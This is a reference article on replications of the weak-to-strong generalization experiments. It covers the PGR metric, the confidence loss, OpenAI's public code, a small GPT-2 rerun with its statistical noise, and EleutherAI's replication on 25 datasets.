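# Replications and robustness of weak-to-strong generalization results

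## The original experiment and the claims it made

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trained on the flawed answers of a less capable model becomes more accurate than the model it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, named the effect and reported it across a wide range of language models. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with different models, datasets and training settings.

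### The problem of the weak supervisor

Developers steer chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. This works only if the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. If a future model wrote a million lines of intricate code, no rater could reliably check whether the code was safe or did what the user asked. The ratings would then contain mistakes, and the human would be a weak supervisor relative to the model.

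One response, called scalable oversight, is to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by giving raters an AI system that points out errors. In the talk *Weak to Strong Generalization*, Burns and Izmailov (2024) presented their work as a complement to this approach, in which they hold the quality of the supervision fixed and study how far the student can surpass it.

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to run that test on, so the OpenAI group used an analogy. A small language model, the supervisor, stood in for the human, and a large one, the student, stood in for the superhuman system. The outcome was hard to predict. Training pushes the student to match its supervisor, mistakes included, and a student that matched perfectly would be only as accurate as the supervisor. But a large model has already learned a great deal about language, science and everyday life from its training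 text, so the weak labels might only need to indicate which task the trainers want. Burns admitted to "conflicting intuitions" about the outcome in a preview talk, also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a few days before the paper came out.

### Supervisor, student and ceiling

Burns and colleagues used a series of base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The models share GPT-4's general architecture and training data, and the computing power used to train them spans seven orders of magnitude. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are not part of the series, so "GPT-2-level" means a model in the series that is roughly as capable as GPT-2.

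For each task the experiment has three steps.

1. **Weak supervisor.** The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, fine-tuning being further training on one particular task. The small model then labels examples it has not trained on. Its predictions are the weak labels.
2. **Strong student.** They fine-tune a larger model on the weak labels.
3. **Strong ceiling.** They fine-tune the same larger model on correct labels instead. Its score is an estimate of the best the larger model can do on the task.

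The researchers then score all three models against correct answers on a test set. Step 2 is usually called naive fine-tuning when it uses only the ordinary training loss.

For the text tasks, the researchers split each dataset in half. They trained the supervisor on one half with its correct labels, then used its predictions on the other half to train the student. These weak labels were soft, meaning probabilities such as 0.7 instead of a yes or no. Training ran for at most two passes over the data, and the researchers stopped it early based on the student's agreement with weak labels on a separate validation set. This stopping rule doesn't use correct answers, which would be missing in the real problem.

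To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

In a hypothetical example, the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling 90% and the student 75%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student at 60% would have a PGR of 0, and a student at 90% a PGR of 1. A student at 54%, worse than its own supervisor, would have a PGR of −0.2.

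PGR can mislead when its denominator, the gap between supervisor and ceiling, is small. If the supervisor scores 98% and the ceiling is 99%, a chance difference of half a point in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. On a saturated dataset, where all three models score close to 100%, PGR is uninformative. PGR also cannot be used to rank students with different ceilings. In a side experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy in their test, to supervise simple classifiers built on two newer vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 42%.

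Other researchers adopted the design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the same three steps and lists later papers that used them, and Anthropic still scored its experiments by PGR in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

### The confidence loss

Naive fine-tuning asks the student to copy. It minimises the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and the weak label, a standard penalty that is lowest when the two probabilities are equal. Burns and colleagues wanted to let the student depart from a label that it had good reason to contradict, and so they added a second term:

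L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is one training example and CE is the cross-entropy. The remaining symbols are:

- f(x), the student's probability that the answer is "yes";
- f_w(x), the weak label, which is the supervisor's probability for the same answer;
- f̂_t(x), the student's own prediction rounded to a firm answer: 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 if it is not;
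- α, a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the student's own answer counts.

The formula is equivalent to training the student toward one blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). When α is 0, this is naive fine-tuning.

Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and the supervisor wrongly gives it a probability of 0.2 while the student gives it 0.6. Naive fine-tuning lowers the student's probability toward 0.2. If α is 0.75 and t is 0.5, the student's 0.6 rounds to 1 because it is above t. The target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training on the same example raises the student's probability instead.

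The added term works the same way when the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, and then it reinforces the student's mistake. The method can only help if the student is usually right when the two disagree. That is a reasonable assumption for a very large student with a very small supervisor, but less so for a student only a little better than its supervisor.

Two details of the method matter for replication. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, which gives the student some time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions count for much. The researchers also set the threshold t separately for each batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions round to "yes", which suits datasets with equal numbers of yes and no answers. They found that this balancing made little difference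 for most datasets but a large difference for a few. It is practical only for classification with a small number of possible answers.

Measurements of agreement between student and supervisor support the idea behind the confidence loss. Under naive fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. The confidence loss lowered the agreement, mostly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even without the confidence loss.

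### What the experiment found

Burns and colleagues tested three settings. The first used 22 public text datasets covering ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects, all converted to yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. In the second, the model had to find the best move in chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The third was reward modeling, a component of RLHF in which the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred. This setting used OpenAI's own data from the training of ChatGPT.

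| Setting | PGR under naive fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | Method that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 text datasets | Above 20% even across very large gaps; often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; above 40% across some small gaps | PGR falls | Training in several small steps |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Extra unsupervised training on the conversations |

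Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes. The best-known results come from the text datasets, with a GPT-2-level model supervising GPT-4. Naive fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap, and the confidence loss raised that to nearly 80%.

The "about half" figure comes from the paper's introduction, but the starting point is lower elsewhere. In the results section, Burns and colleagues report that the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for their smallest supervisor and largest student, and an appendix gives averages of around 0.2 and 0.8. In their talk, Burns and Izmailov put the starting point at roughly 30%. The end point is the same everywhere, but the gain from the confidence loss is about 30 percentage points of PGR using the introduction's figure and about 55 using the results section's. Researchers comparing a replication's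 gain with the original have to choose a baseline, and the lower one has more detailed support.

Burns and Izmailov reported accuracy of about 62% for the GPT-2-level supervisor and about 90% for GPT-4 trained with correct labels. Given that gap, a student with a PGR of 25% would score 69%, one with a PGR of 50% would score 76%, and one with a PGR of 80% would score roughly 84%. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

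The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning for smaller students, and it gave little or no help when supervisor and student were close in size. In the preview talk, Burns said it brought large improvements on about three quarters of the text tasks. Burns and Izmailov later said it hurt performance on two or three of the 22 datasets, and that these tended to be odd cases where bigger models did not reliably do better even with correct labels.

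For chess, the researchers used a different remedy, called bootstrapping. The small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then labeled data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This raised PGR on chess, especially for large students, but helped only slightly on text and not at all on reward modeling. The chess results also show a limitation of PGR, which compares the student with its supervisor but not with the same student before fine-tuning. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than they would have with no fine-tuning, and PGR doesn't capture that loss.

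The most disappointing results came from reward modeling, the setting closest to how developers align chatbots. Neither bootstrapping nor the confidence loss helped. First training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. Also stopping training at the ideal point brought PGR to 30–40%, but finding that point required the correct labels, so the researchers called it cheating. The stopping point mattered because students could overfit to the weak labels, gaining accuracy early in training and losing it later.

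### Safeguards and cautions

Burns and colleagues checked students against correct answers many times while developing their methods, which risks producing a method that suits only the data at hand. To reduce this risk, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the text tasks out of development, and tuned training settings only on smaller models and eight of the datasets. The best-known result, nearly 80% with GPT-4 as the student, therefore comes from a model that was not used for tuning. This strengthens the result, but does not show that it would hold for models from another developer.

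They presented their methods as proofs of concept, did not recommend them for practical use, and reported that none worked in every setting. They also named two ways in which the analogy might make the results look too good. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans say, including their errors, whereas today's large models have had no particular training in predicting small ones. The text tasks may also resemble material that the student saw in pretraining, which would make its ability unusually easy to bring out. The image experiment is relevant to this second concern, because the vision models had never trained on labels of any kind and PGR was still around 40–60%.

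To test the worry about copying, the researchers made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to the text of every question. Average PGR fell to 0.002 under naive fine-tuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss. The gains therefore depend on the supervisor's errors being hard for the student to reproduce, and a different supervisor could make errors that are easier to copy.

In 2023 the group wrote that RLHF without further work "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) softened "will likely" to "may" in the conference paper of the same title. The headline numbers did not change.

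Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment exactly, because the models and the reward-modeling data were private. The plots also identify the text datasets only by shuffled numbers, so outsiders cannot compare results dataset by dataset. OpenAI released code, but every replication has had to change at least the models, and that change alone may explain a failure to match the original results.

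### Four claims that others could test

The results contain several claims of different strength, and evidence against one can leave the others standing.

- **(a) Students beat their supervisors under naive fine-tuning.** This is the basic effect. It predicts a PGR above 0 with no special method, and it does not require a large PGR.
- **(b) They do so across tasks.** Burns and colleagues found positive PGR in text, chess and reward modeling, at very different levels. A replication on text classification alone can support this claim only in part.
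- **(c) The confidence loss adds a large gain.** The original evidence covers text classification with a student far larger than its supervisor. For small students the original results already show no gain or a slight loss, so a null result with small models agrees with the 2023 paper.
- **(d) Gains change with model size and with the gap between the models.** The direction depends on the task. With the supervisor held fixed, a larger student raised PGR on text and lowered it on chess. Testing this takes many model pairs, since a single supervisor and a single student give one point and no trend.

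## OpenAI's public code and the first small-scale reruns

On 14 December 2023, the day Burns and colleagues announced their results, OpenAI released code that runs a version of the experiment on public models. The repository, openai/weak-to-strong, is under the MIT License, so anyone may reuse it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later based its replication partly on this code. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues released code from Anthropic's 2026 experiments.

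### What the code reproduces

Ecoffet, Joglekar and colleagues, who wrote the repository's code, warn at the top of its front page that the code is "not well tested" and that its settings differ from the paper's. They report results qualitatively similar to the paper's "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds".

The main program handles only yes-or-no text classification, with no chess task or bootstrapping. Three of its five datasets (SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA) are among the original 22. The other two are Amazon product reviews and Anthropic's public data on which chatbot responses people preferred. The Anthropic dataset looks like a substitute for OpenAI's private reward-modeling data, but the task is different. In the paper, the model scored two responses to the same conversation and predicted that the one with the higher score was preferred. In the code, the model gets only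 one response and must predict whether a rater preferred it to another that it isn't shown.

Users can choose among three losses: ordinary cross-entropy, the confidence loss, and a "product" loss whose target multiplies the student's probabilities by the supervisor's. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the product loss beat naive fine-tuning on two text tasks but did worse than the confidence loss.

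The code by Ecoffet and colleagues departs from the paper in several ways:

| Setting | 2023 paper | Public code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Private base models from the GPT-4 family | Four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Qwen, Alibaba's open model family |
| End of training | Early stopping, based on weak labels | Always two full passes over the data |
| Multiple-choice questions | Several question-answer pairs from each question | One randomly chosen answer per question |
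| Initial output layer | Copied from the model's weights for "0" and "1" | All zeros |
| Weight α in the confidence loss | Rises steadily to 0.5 or 0.75 over the first 20% of training | Creeps up to 0.05 over the first 10%, then jumps to 0.5 |

The last row looks like a bug. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/weak-to-strong issues and pull requests* lists a user's proposed fix to make the confidence loss "scale up correctly", which was still open about eleven months after the release. Anyone who ran the unmodified code and saw no benefit from the confidence loss did not test exactly the published method. Another user asked in the first weeks why accuracy was "considerably lower than reported", and that question was also still open.

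The repository also includes the image experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor. AlexNet scores 56.6%, and the two students reach 61.9% and 66.6%, against ceilings of 64.5% and 74.0%. These accuracies give PGRs of 0.67 and 0.57, compared with 0.58 and 0.42 in the paper. No accuracy changed by more than 2.4 percentage points between the two versions, but PGR rose by 9 points for the first student and 16 for the second. Ecoffet and colleagues caution that randomness may prevent exact reproduction. However, the test set has 10,000 images, and a change of 2.4 points is more than chance in the choice of images would normally produce, so some training detail probably differed as well.

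### A rerun with two GPT-2 models

The larger Qwen models need several graphics cards, so people with modest equipment tend to start with GPT-2. One user, in a step-by-step guide for newcomers to alignment research, rented a single card with 48 gigabytes of memory, changed one line of code to suit newer libraries, and ran the two smallest GPT-2 models. These have about 124 million and 355 million parameters, a factor of three apart, which is much smaller than the largest gaps in the original experiment.

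The guide's command specifies only the two models, so the dataset (SciQ), loss (cross-entropy) and seed (0) were the defaults. The default settings allow up to 20,000 training examples and 10,000 test questions, but SciQ has only 11,679 training questions and 1,000 test questions, according to TensorFlow's catalog entry, *sciq*. These are exam-style science questions written by crowd workers. The program pairs each question with one proposed answer, which is correct about half the time, and the model has to classify that answer as right or wrong. After the usual split, each model trained on about 5,840 examples.

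| Model | Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt2 | Correct labels | 0.650 |
| gpt2-medium | Correct labels | 0.699 |
| gpt2 | From gpt2 | 0.652 |
| gpt2-medium | From gpt2 | 0.655 |
| gpt2-medium | From gpt2-medium | 0.689 |

With gpt2 as the supervisor and gpt2-medium as the student,

PGR = (0.655 − 0.650) / (0.699 − 0.650) = 0.005 / 0.049 ≈ 0.10

The student beat its supervisor, as claim (a) predicts, but by only five questions out of 1,000. In the same-size runs, where each model learned from its own labels, gpt2's score rose by two questions and gpt2-medium's fell by ten. Neither run involved a more capable student, so changes of this size evidently occur without any weak-to-strong effect.

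### How noise in three scores becomes noise in PGR

A test score is an estimate, because another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.5 percentage points at 65% accuracy and 1,000 questions.

PGR combines three such scores and then divides by the gap between two of them. The calculation below is this reference's own. It uses the standard approximation for small errors, in which each score's error counts in proportion to how strongly PGR depends on that score. Write G for the gap between supervisor and ceiling, and P for the PGR. A small rise in the student's score changes PGR by 1/G times the rise. For the supervisor's score the factor is −(1 − P)/G, and for the ceiling it is −P/G. If the three errors are independent, squaring and adding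 gives

variance of PGR ≈ [σ²(student) + (1 − P)² σ²(weak) + P² σ²(ceiling)] / G²

where each σ is the standard error of that model's accuracy.

In the GPT-2 rerun, all three standard errors are about 0.015, P is 0.10 and G is 0.049. The square root of the bracket is 0.020, and dividing by 0.049 gives a standard error of 0.41. A rough 95% interval for the PGR runs from −0.7 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with a student much worse than its supervisor or one that nearly reaches its ceiling. The interval is rough because the gap of 4.9 points has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the formula is unreliable for a ratio whose denominator might be close to zero.

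A wider gap makes the standard error of PGR smaller. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72.5% and the ceiling 85%, then G is 0.25, P is 0.5, and the standard error on 1,000 questions is 0.07.

| Test questions | Standard error of PGR in the GPT-2 rerun (G = 0.049) | Standard error of PGR with the wider gap (G = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
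| 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The two smallest test sets are realistic, since the repository's original script used 200 test questions by default and 100 in its example command. The GPT-2 pair would need about 17,000 test questions to bring the standard error down to 0.1, which is more than SciQ contains in all its splits together. Other things being equal, doubling the gap halves the standard error, as does using four times as many test questions.

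Assuming independent errors overstates the uncertainty here, because all the models answer the same questions. If the test set contains many hard ones, every score drops, and part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from another. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference between two models question by question and reporting the standard error of that paired difference. If gpt2 and its student gave different answers to 15% of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 1.2 points instead of 2.1. The standard error of PGR would be about 0.25 instead of 0.41, which is still more than twice the measured PGR. The repository's code saves each model's answer to every test question, so users can calculate the actual standard errors.

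### Variation between training runs

None of this accounts for variation in training. In OpenAI's code, the seed determines which answer accompanies each question, which half of the data goes to the supervisor, and the order of the examples. Changing the seed therefore changes the test items as well as the training. The rerun used only one seed, so its results can't be used to estimate how much the scores vary between seeds.

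Studies of other fine-tuning tasks suggest that accuracy can vary widely with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset that is also among OpenAI's 22, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points (a variance of 12.21). Larger models can also be sensitive to the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. By that paper's estimate, detecting a 6.3-point effect takes about 11 runs per condition, and detecting a 3.2-point effect takes about 40. The model sends each piece of text through only part of its network, which may have made it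 unusually sensitive to the seed.

If seeds added a standard deviation of one point to each score in the GPT-2 rerun, the standard error of PGR would grow from 0.41 to about 0.50. With two points, it would be about 0.69. Averaging over several training runs reduces this part of the error, but adding test questions does not. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a related distinction between noise from the choice of questions and noise from randomness in a model's answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, adding averaging over repeated answers to a paired comparison cut the error by a factor of two to four. A trained yes-or-no classifier gives the same answer every time, so in the GPT-2 rerun the averaging has to be over retrained models.

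### Differences between methods

Comparing two training methods on the same model pair is simpler because both have the same supervisor and ceiling, so the difference in PGR equals the difference between the two students' accuracies divided by G. Dividing by G still makes a small difference in accuracy look large.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports results on SciQ, using hyperparameters from OpenAI's repository. The supervisor, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 83.8%. With naive fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter student reached 87.3% against a ceiling of 90.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter student reached 88.6% against a ceiling of 93.5%. These are PGRs of 56.5% and 49.5%. On 1,000 test questions, the students' gains of 3.5 and 4.8 points over the supervisor are about two and three times their standard errors, even without adjusting for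 the fact that the models answered the same questions. This is much better evidence for the basic effect than the GPT-2 rerun.

The same experiment is much weaker evidence for the paper's new method, which begins by filtering the weak labels. Filtering raised the smaller student's accuracy from 87.3% to 87.7%, or four questions in 1,000, which the paper reports as a PGR gain of 6.4 points. If the two versions of the student disagreed on only 5% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.7 points, nearly twice the improvement. The full method added 1.1 points for the larger student, which is more suggestive but would still need repeated runs to confirm.

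Narrow gaps can also produce PGR values above 100%. *EnsemW2S* (2025), which combines several weak models into one supervisor, reports such a value on SciQ when gpt2-medium supervises gpt2-large, meaning that the student scored higher than the same model trained on correct labels. The method brought no improvement when the smallest GPT-2 was paired with gpt2-xl or larger models. A PGR above 100% can reflect a real gain, since training on correct labels gives only an estimate of the best score a model can reach. But when the two models are neighboring GPT-2 sizes, a few questions answered correctly by chance can have the same effect.

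The choice of model pair strongly affects how reliably a single run can detect the benefit of the confidence loss. The loss originally raised PGR by 0.30 to 0.55, depending on the baseline. With OpenAI's gap of about 28 points, that is 84 to 154 more correct answers per 1,000 questions, which would be hard to miss in a single run. With the GPT-2 pair, it would be 15 to 27 more, while the standard error of the difference between two independently scored students is about 21 questions. A single run on that pair could easily miss a gain as large as the original or show one that does not exist.

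## EleutherAI's replication on 25 datasets

Repeating an experiment on many datasets helps separate a real gain from noise, because a real effect, unlike chance, should usually point the same way. EleutherAI used 25 datasets and a wider gap in model size than in the GPT-2 rerun. Adam Scherlis, Alex Mallen, Lucia Quirke and Nora Belrose published the results in a 2024 blog post, *Experiments in weak-to-strong generalization*. They found the basic effect on every dataset that could show it, then tried several changes to enlarge it, with little success.

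### Models, data and training

The weak supervisor is Qwen1.5 0.5B, an Alibaba model with about half a billion parameters. The strong student is Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion. In the original study, OpenAI took all its language models from one series. Using models from different developers could affect the result. Burns and colleagues found that students gain more when the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate, and errors from another model family may be harder for the student to copy.

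OpenAI's model sizes are private, so to compare this pair with OpenAI's, EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. Under these assumptions, the student took about 256 times as much compute to train as the supervisor, and GPT-4 took about 60,000 times as much as the student. The estimate is rough because the second assumption requires developers to increase the amount of training text in proportion to model size, which may not hold across two companies. It still puts the student far below, in training compute, the models for which the confidence loss worked so well in 2023.

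The datasets are the original 22, with SciQ counted twice (with and without a passage of supporting evidence for each question), plus two more. As in the original design, the team split each dataset into separate training sets for the supervisor and the student, a validation set with weak labels for early stopping, and a test set with correct labels.

Training lasts three passes over the data, compared with at most two in the original. Extra passes give the student more opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Early stopping only partly counters this, because the validation labels contain the same kinds of mistakes.

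The team fine-tuned both models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs much less memory than ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which is 8 here. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, but B and A together contain only 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. The correction can therefore change the matrix in only a few independent directions.

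The learning rates, which set the size of each training step, were 0.0005 for the supervisor and 0.00008 for the student. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), a follow-up study with the same two models, used the same rates and reports tuning them with correct labels on BoolQ and a set of Amazon reviews. If the blog post's rates came from the same tuning, correct labels had a small influence on its setup, but only through those two datasets.

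The default loss in these experiments includes the confidence loss, with its weight α at 0.5, even though EleutherAI calls its basic method "vanilla" training. The comparison of losses includes separate runs with plain cross-entropy.

### Scoring by ROC AUC

Burns and colleagues scored text classification by accuracy, but EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a yes-or-no task, this is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. Random guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every "yes" example above every "no" example gives 1.

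If a model gives two "yes" examples probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, and two "no" examples 0.80 and 0.70, a cutoff of 0.5 labels all four "yes" and accuracy is 50%. The AUC is still 1, because both "yes" examples rank above both "no" examples. AUC measures how well the model's probabilities separate the two kinds of example, so a badly placed cutoff doesn't affect it.

AUC suits an experiment about what a student has learned, but using it changes the meaning of PGR. If the supervisor labels too many examples "yes", a student that learns the same bias can lose accuracy without losing AUC. A PGR of 0.5 calculated from AUC is therefore not equivalent to a PGR of 0.5 calculated from accuracy.

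### Positive PGR on 21 datasets

On four of the 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all had AUC above 0.999. These saturated datasets were OpenBookQA, which contains elementary science questions, and three of the ETHICS datasets, which contain moral judgments about everyday situations. The team left all four out of its other results.

Scores that high are surprising for a supervisor with half a billion parameters, and EleutherAI does not explain them. One possibility is that the yes-or-no versions of these datasets contain an accidental clue to the right answer, such as a difference in formatting. Excluding the four datasets removes the obvious cases, but a weaker clue in another dataset could go unnoticed.

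PGR was above 0 on all 21 remaining datasets, which is strong evidence for the basic effect even though each individual result is noisy. The post does not mention repeated runs with different seeds, so each result is best treated as a single run, and chance in training might explain a positive PGR on a few datasets. But if each student were equally likely to score above or below its supervisor, the probability of all 21 scoring above would be about 1 in 2 million (1/2²¹).

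This result appears to come from the default loss, which includes a confidence term, so it is not a pure test of claim (a), which concerns naive fine-tuning. The later comparison of losses suggests that this matters little at this scale, since removing the term made no clear difference on average. The experiment used only text classification and one model pair, so it tests only part of claim (b), about different tasks, and does not test claim (d), about model size.

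The consistency is also only in the sign of PGR, as EleutherAI found that its size varied strongly between datasets. HellaSwag, at least, may have had the opposite problem to saturation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which reused the team's code with other models, dropped HellaSwag because both weak and strong models often scored below 60% accuracy. It describes this as consistent with the earlier replication. When even the ceiling is near chance, the gap is again too narrow for PGR to mean much.

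### Retraining the student on its own labels

The team's attempts to improve on the basic method start from an explanation of why it works at all. Burns and colleagues proposed that the intended task is already salient to the strong model, meaning that pretraining has made it easy to pick up. EleutherAI compares this to a prior in Bayesian statistics, a degree of belief held before seeing the data. The student starts with a strong prior in favor of the true answers, while the weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own habits. In symbols,

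log [P(truth | labels) / P(copy | labels)] = log [P(truth) / P(copy)] + log [P(labels | truth) / P(labels | copy)]

"Truth" is the hypothesis that the labels follow the correct answers, and "copy" is the hypothesis that they follow the supervisor's habits. The first term on the right is the head start that pretraining gives "truth". The second is negative because the supervisor did produce the labels, and it becomes more negative as examples accumulate. To take invented numbers, if the head start were 1,000 to 1 and each example favored "copy" by a factor of 1.01, about 700 examples would cancel it. Fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian updating, but the formula explains why a student might improve at first and then start imitating the supervisor, and why keeping the student close to its pretrained state might help.

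One way to do that is strong-to-strong training, in which the trained student relabels the strong training set and a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B learns from the new labels. Suppose the supervisor's labels are 70% correct and the student's are 76% correct. A fresh copy that imitated its labels perfectly would then be 76% correct instead of 70%, and any further generalization would raise its accuracy above that.

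This depends on the student's labels being better than the supervisor's on the examples it trained on, where it had the most opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes. A student can beat its supervisor on new questions and still repeat many of the wrong labels from its training set. EleutherAI also notes that repeating the process for many rounds might lead the student to settle on whatever pattern is most natural to it, whether or not that pattern is related to the task.

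EleutherAI tried two rounds and found no consistent improvement over the first student. In bootstrapping, which helped OpenAI's models on chess, each round uses a larger model. EleutherAI kept the student the same size, so the later rounds added no new ability.

### Three changes to the loss

EleutherAI compared plain cross-entropy with three alternatives. The first is the confidence loss, which blends the weak label with the student's own rounded answer. Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold separately for each batch, but EleutherAI processed one example at a time to save memory, accumulating gradients over 32 examples before each weight update. It therefore set the threshold to the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions, which still rounds about half of them to "yes".

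The second alternative, the entropy loss, leaves the student's answer unrounded:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · H(f(x))

H is the entropy of the student's prediction, which is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. The added term therefore rewards certainty in either direction. Unlike the confidence loss, it has no threshold to keep the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers in balance. A student that confidently answered "yes" to everything would minimize the entropy term, and only the loss on the weak labels would penalize it.

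The third, the confidence-window loss, is ordinary cross-entropy with some examples left out. The student trains only on examples where its prediction is within a distance t of 0.5, and the team set t to the median confidence of the weak labels. For instance, if half the weak labels lie between 0.2 and 0.8, t is 0.3, and the student skips every example where it predicts a probability below 0.2 or above 0.8. The weak label for a skipped example can't change the student's prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong.

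The table shows how these losses differ in an example where the weak label is 0.2, α is 0.5, t is 0.3 and the student's answer rounds to "yes". It gives the strength of each loss's pull toward "no", measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)). The values are this reference's own calculation.

| Loss | Student's probability is 0.6 | Student's probability is 0.9 |
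|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Confidence loss | 0 | 0.30 |
| Entropy loss | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Confidence window | 0.40 | 0 |

In this case, the confidence loss completely protects the low-confidence student, but the window does not protect it. For the high-confidence student, the window removes the pull, while the other two losses only weaken it. The entropy term has little effect near 0.5, where the student is least confident and a small push could most easily change its answer.

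EleutherAI found that none of the three alternatives was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. Only the confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit, and the team reported statistical tests for it.

### Why three tests of the confidence loss disagree

The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A one-sided paired t-test gave p = .135, and a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = .079. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the loss had no real effect. Both values are above the usual .05 threshold, and EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for a benefit on a typical dataset was weak.

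A simpler test gives a different impression. If the loss made no difference, each dataset would be like a coin toss. The probability of 16 or more heads in 21 tosses is

p = [C(21,16) + C(21,17) + … + C(21,21)] / 2²¹ = 27,896 / 2,097,152 ≈ .013

where C(21,16) is the number of ways to choose 16 datasets out of 21. This is called a sign test. The sign test and the reconstructions that follow are this reference's own calculations.

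| Test | What it uses from each dataset | p | p if wins and losses had similar sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Direction of the difference | .013 | .013 |
| Wilcoxon | Direction, and rank of its size | .079 | about .02 |
| Paired t-test | The difference itself | .135 | about .006 |

The last column shows the p-values the tests would have given for 16 wins and 5 losses of comparable size (exactly equal size for the t-test). All three are below .05. The two published p-values are much higher, so the wins and losses must have been uneven in size.

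The Wilcoxon result indicates that the losses tended to be larger than the wins. The test ranks the 21 differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 21 for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the losses. A p-value of .079 corresponds to a sum of about 75, so the five losses had an average rank of about 15, while the 16 wins averaged slightly below 10. If the wins and losses had been similar in size, both averages would have been close to 11.

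The t-test fits the same pattern. Its p-value corresponds to a t statistic of about 1.13, so the average gain was only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the differences. If all the wins were the same size and all the losses were the same size, each loss would have to be about 1.9 times as large as a win to produce this t statistic. One or two very large wins could also produce it, because they increase the standard deviation along with the average, but the ranks make that less likely to be the whole explanation.

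The confidence loss probably helped a little on most datasets and hurt more on a few. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because even if the size of an effect were unrelated to its direction, the five datasets where it hurt would have an average rank of 15 or higher about one time in twenty. EleutherAI plotted the comparison as PGR, and if the tests also used PGR, some of the largest differences may come from datasets with a narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling.

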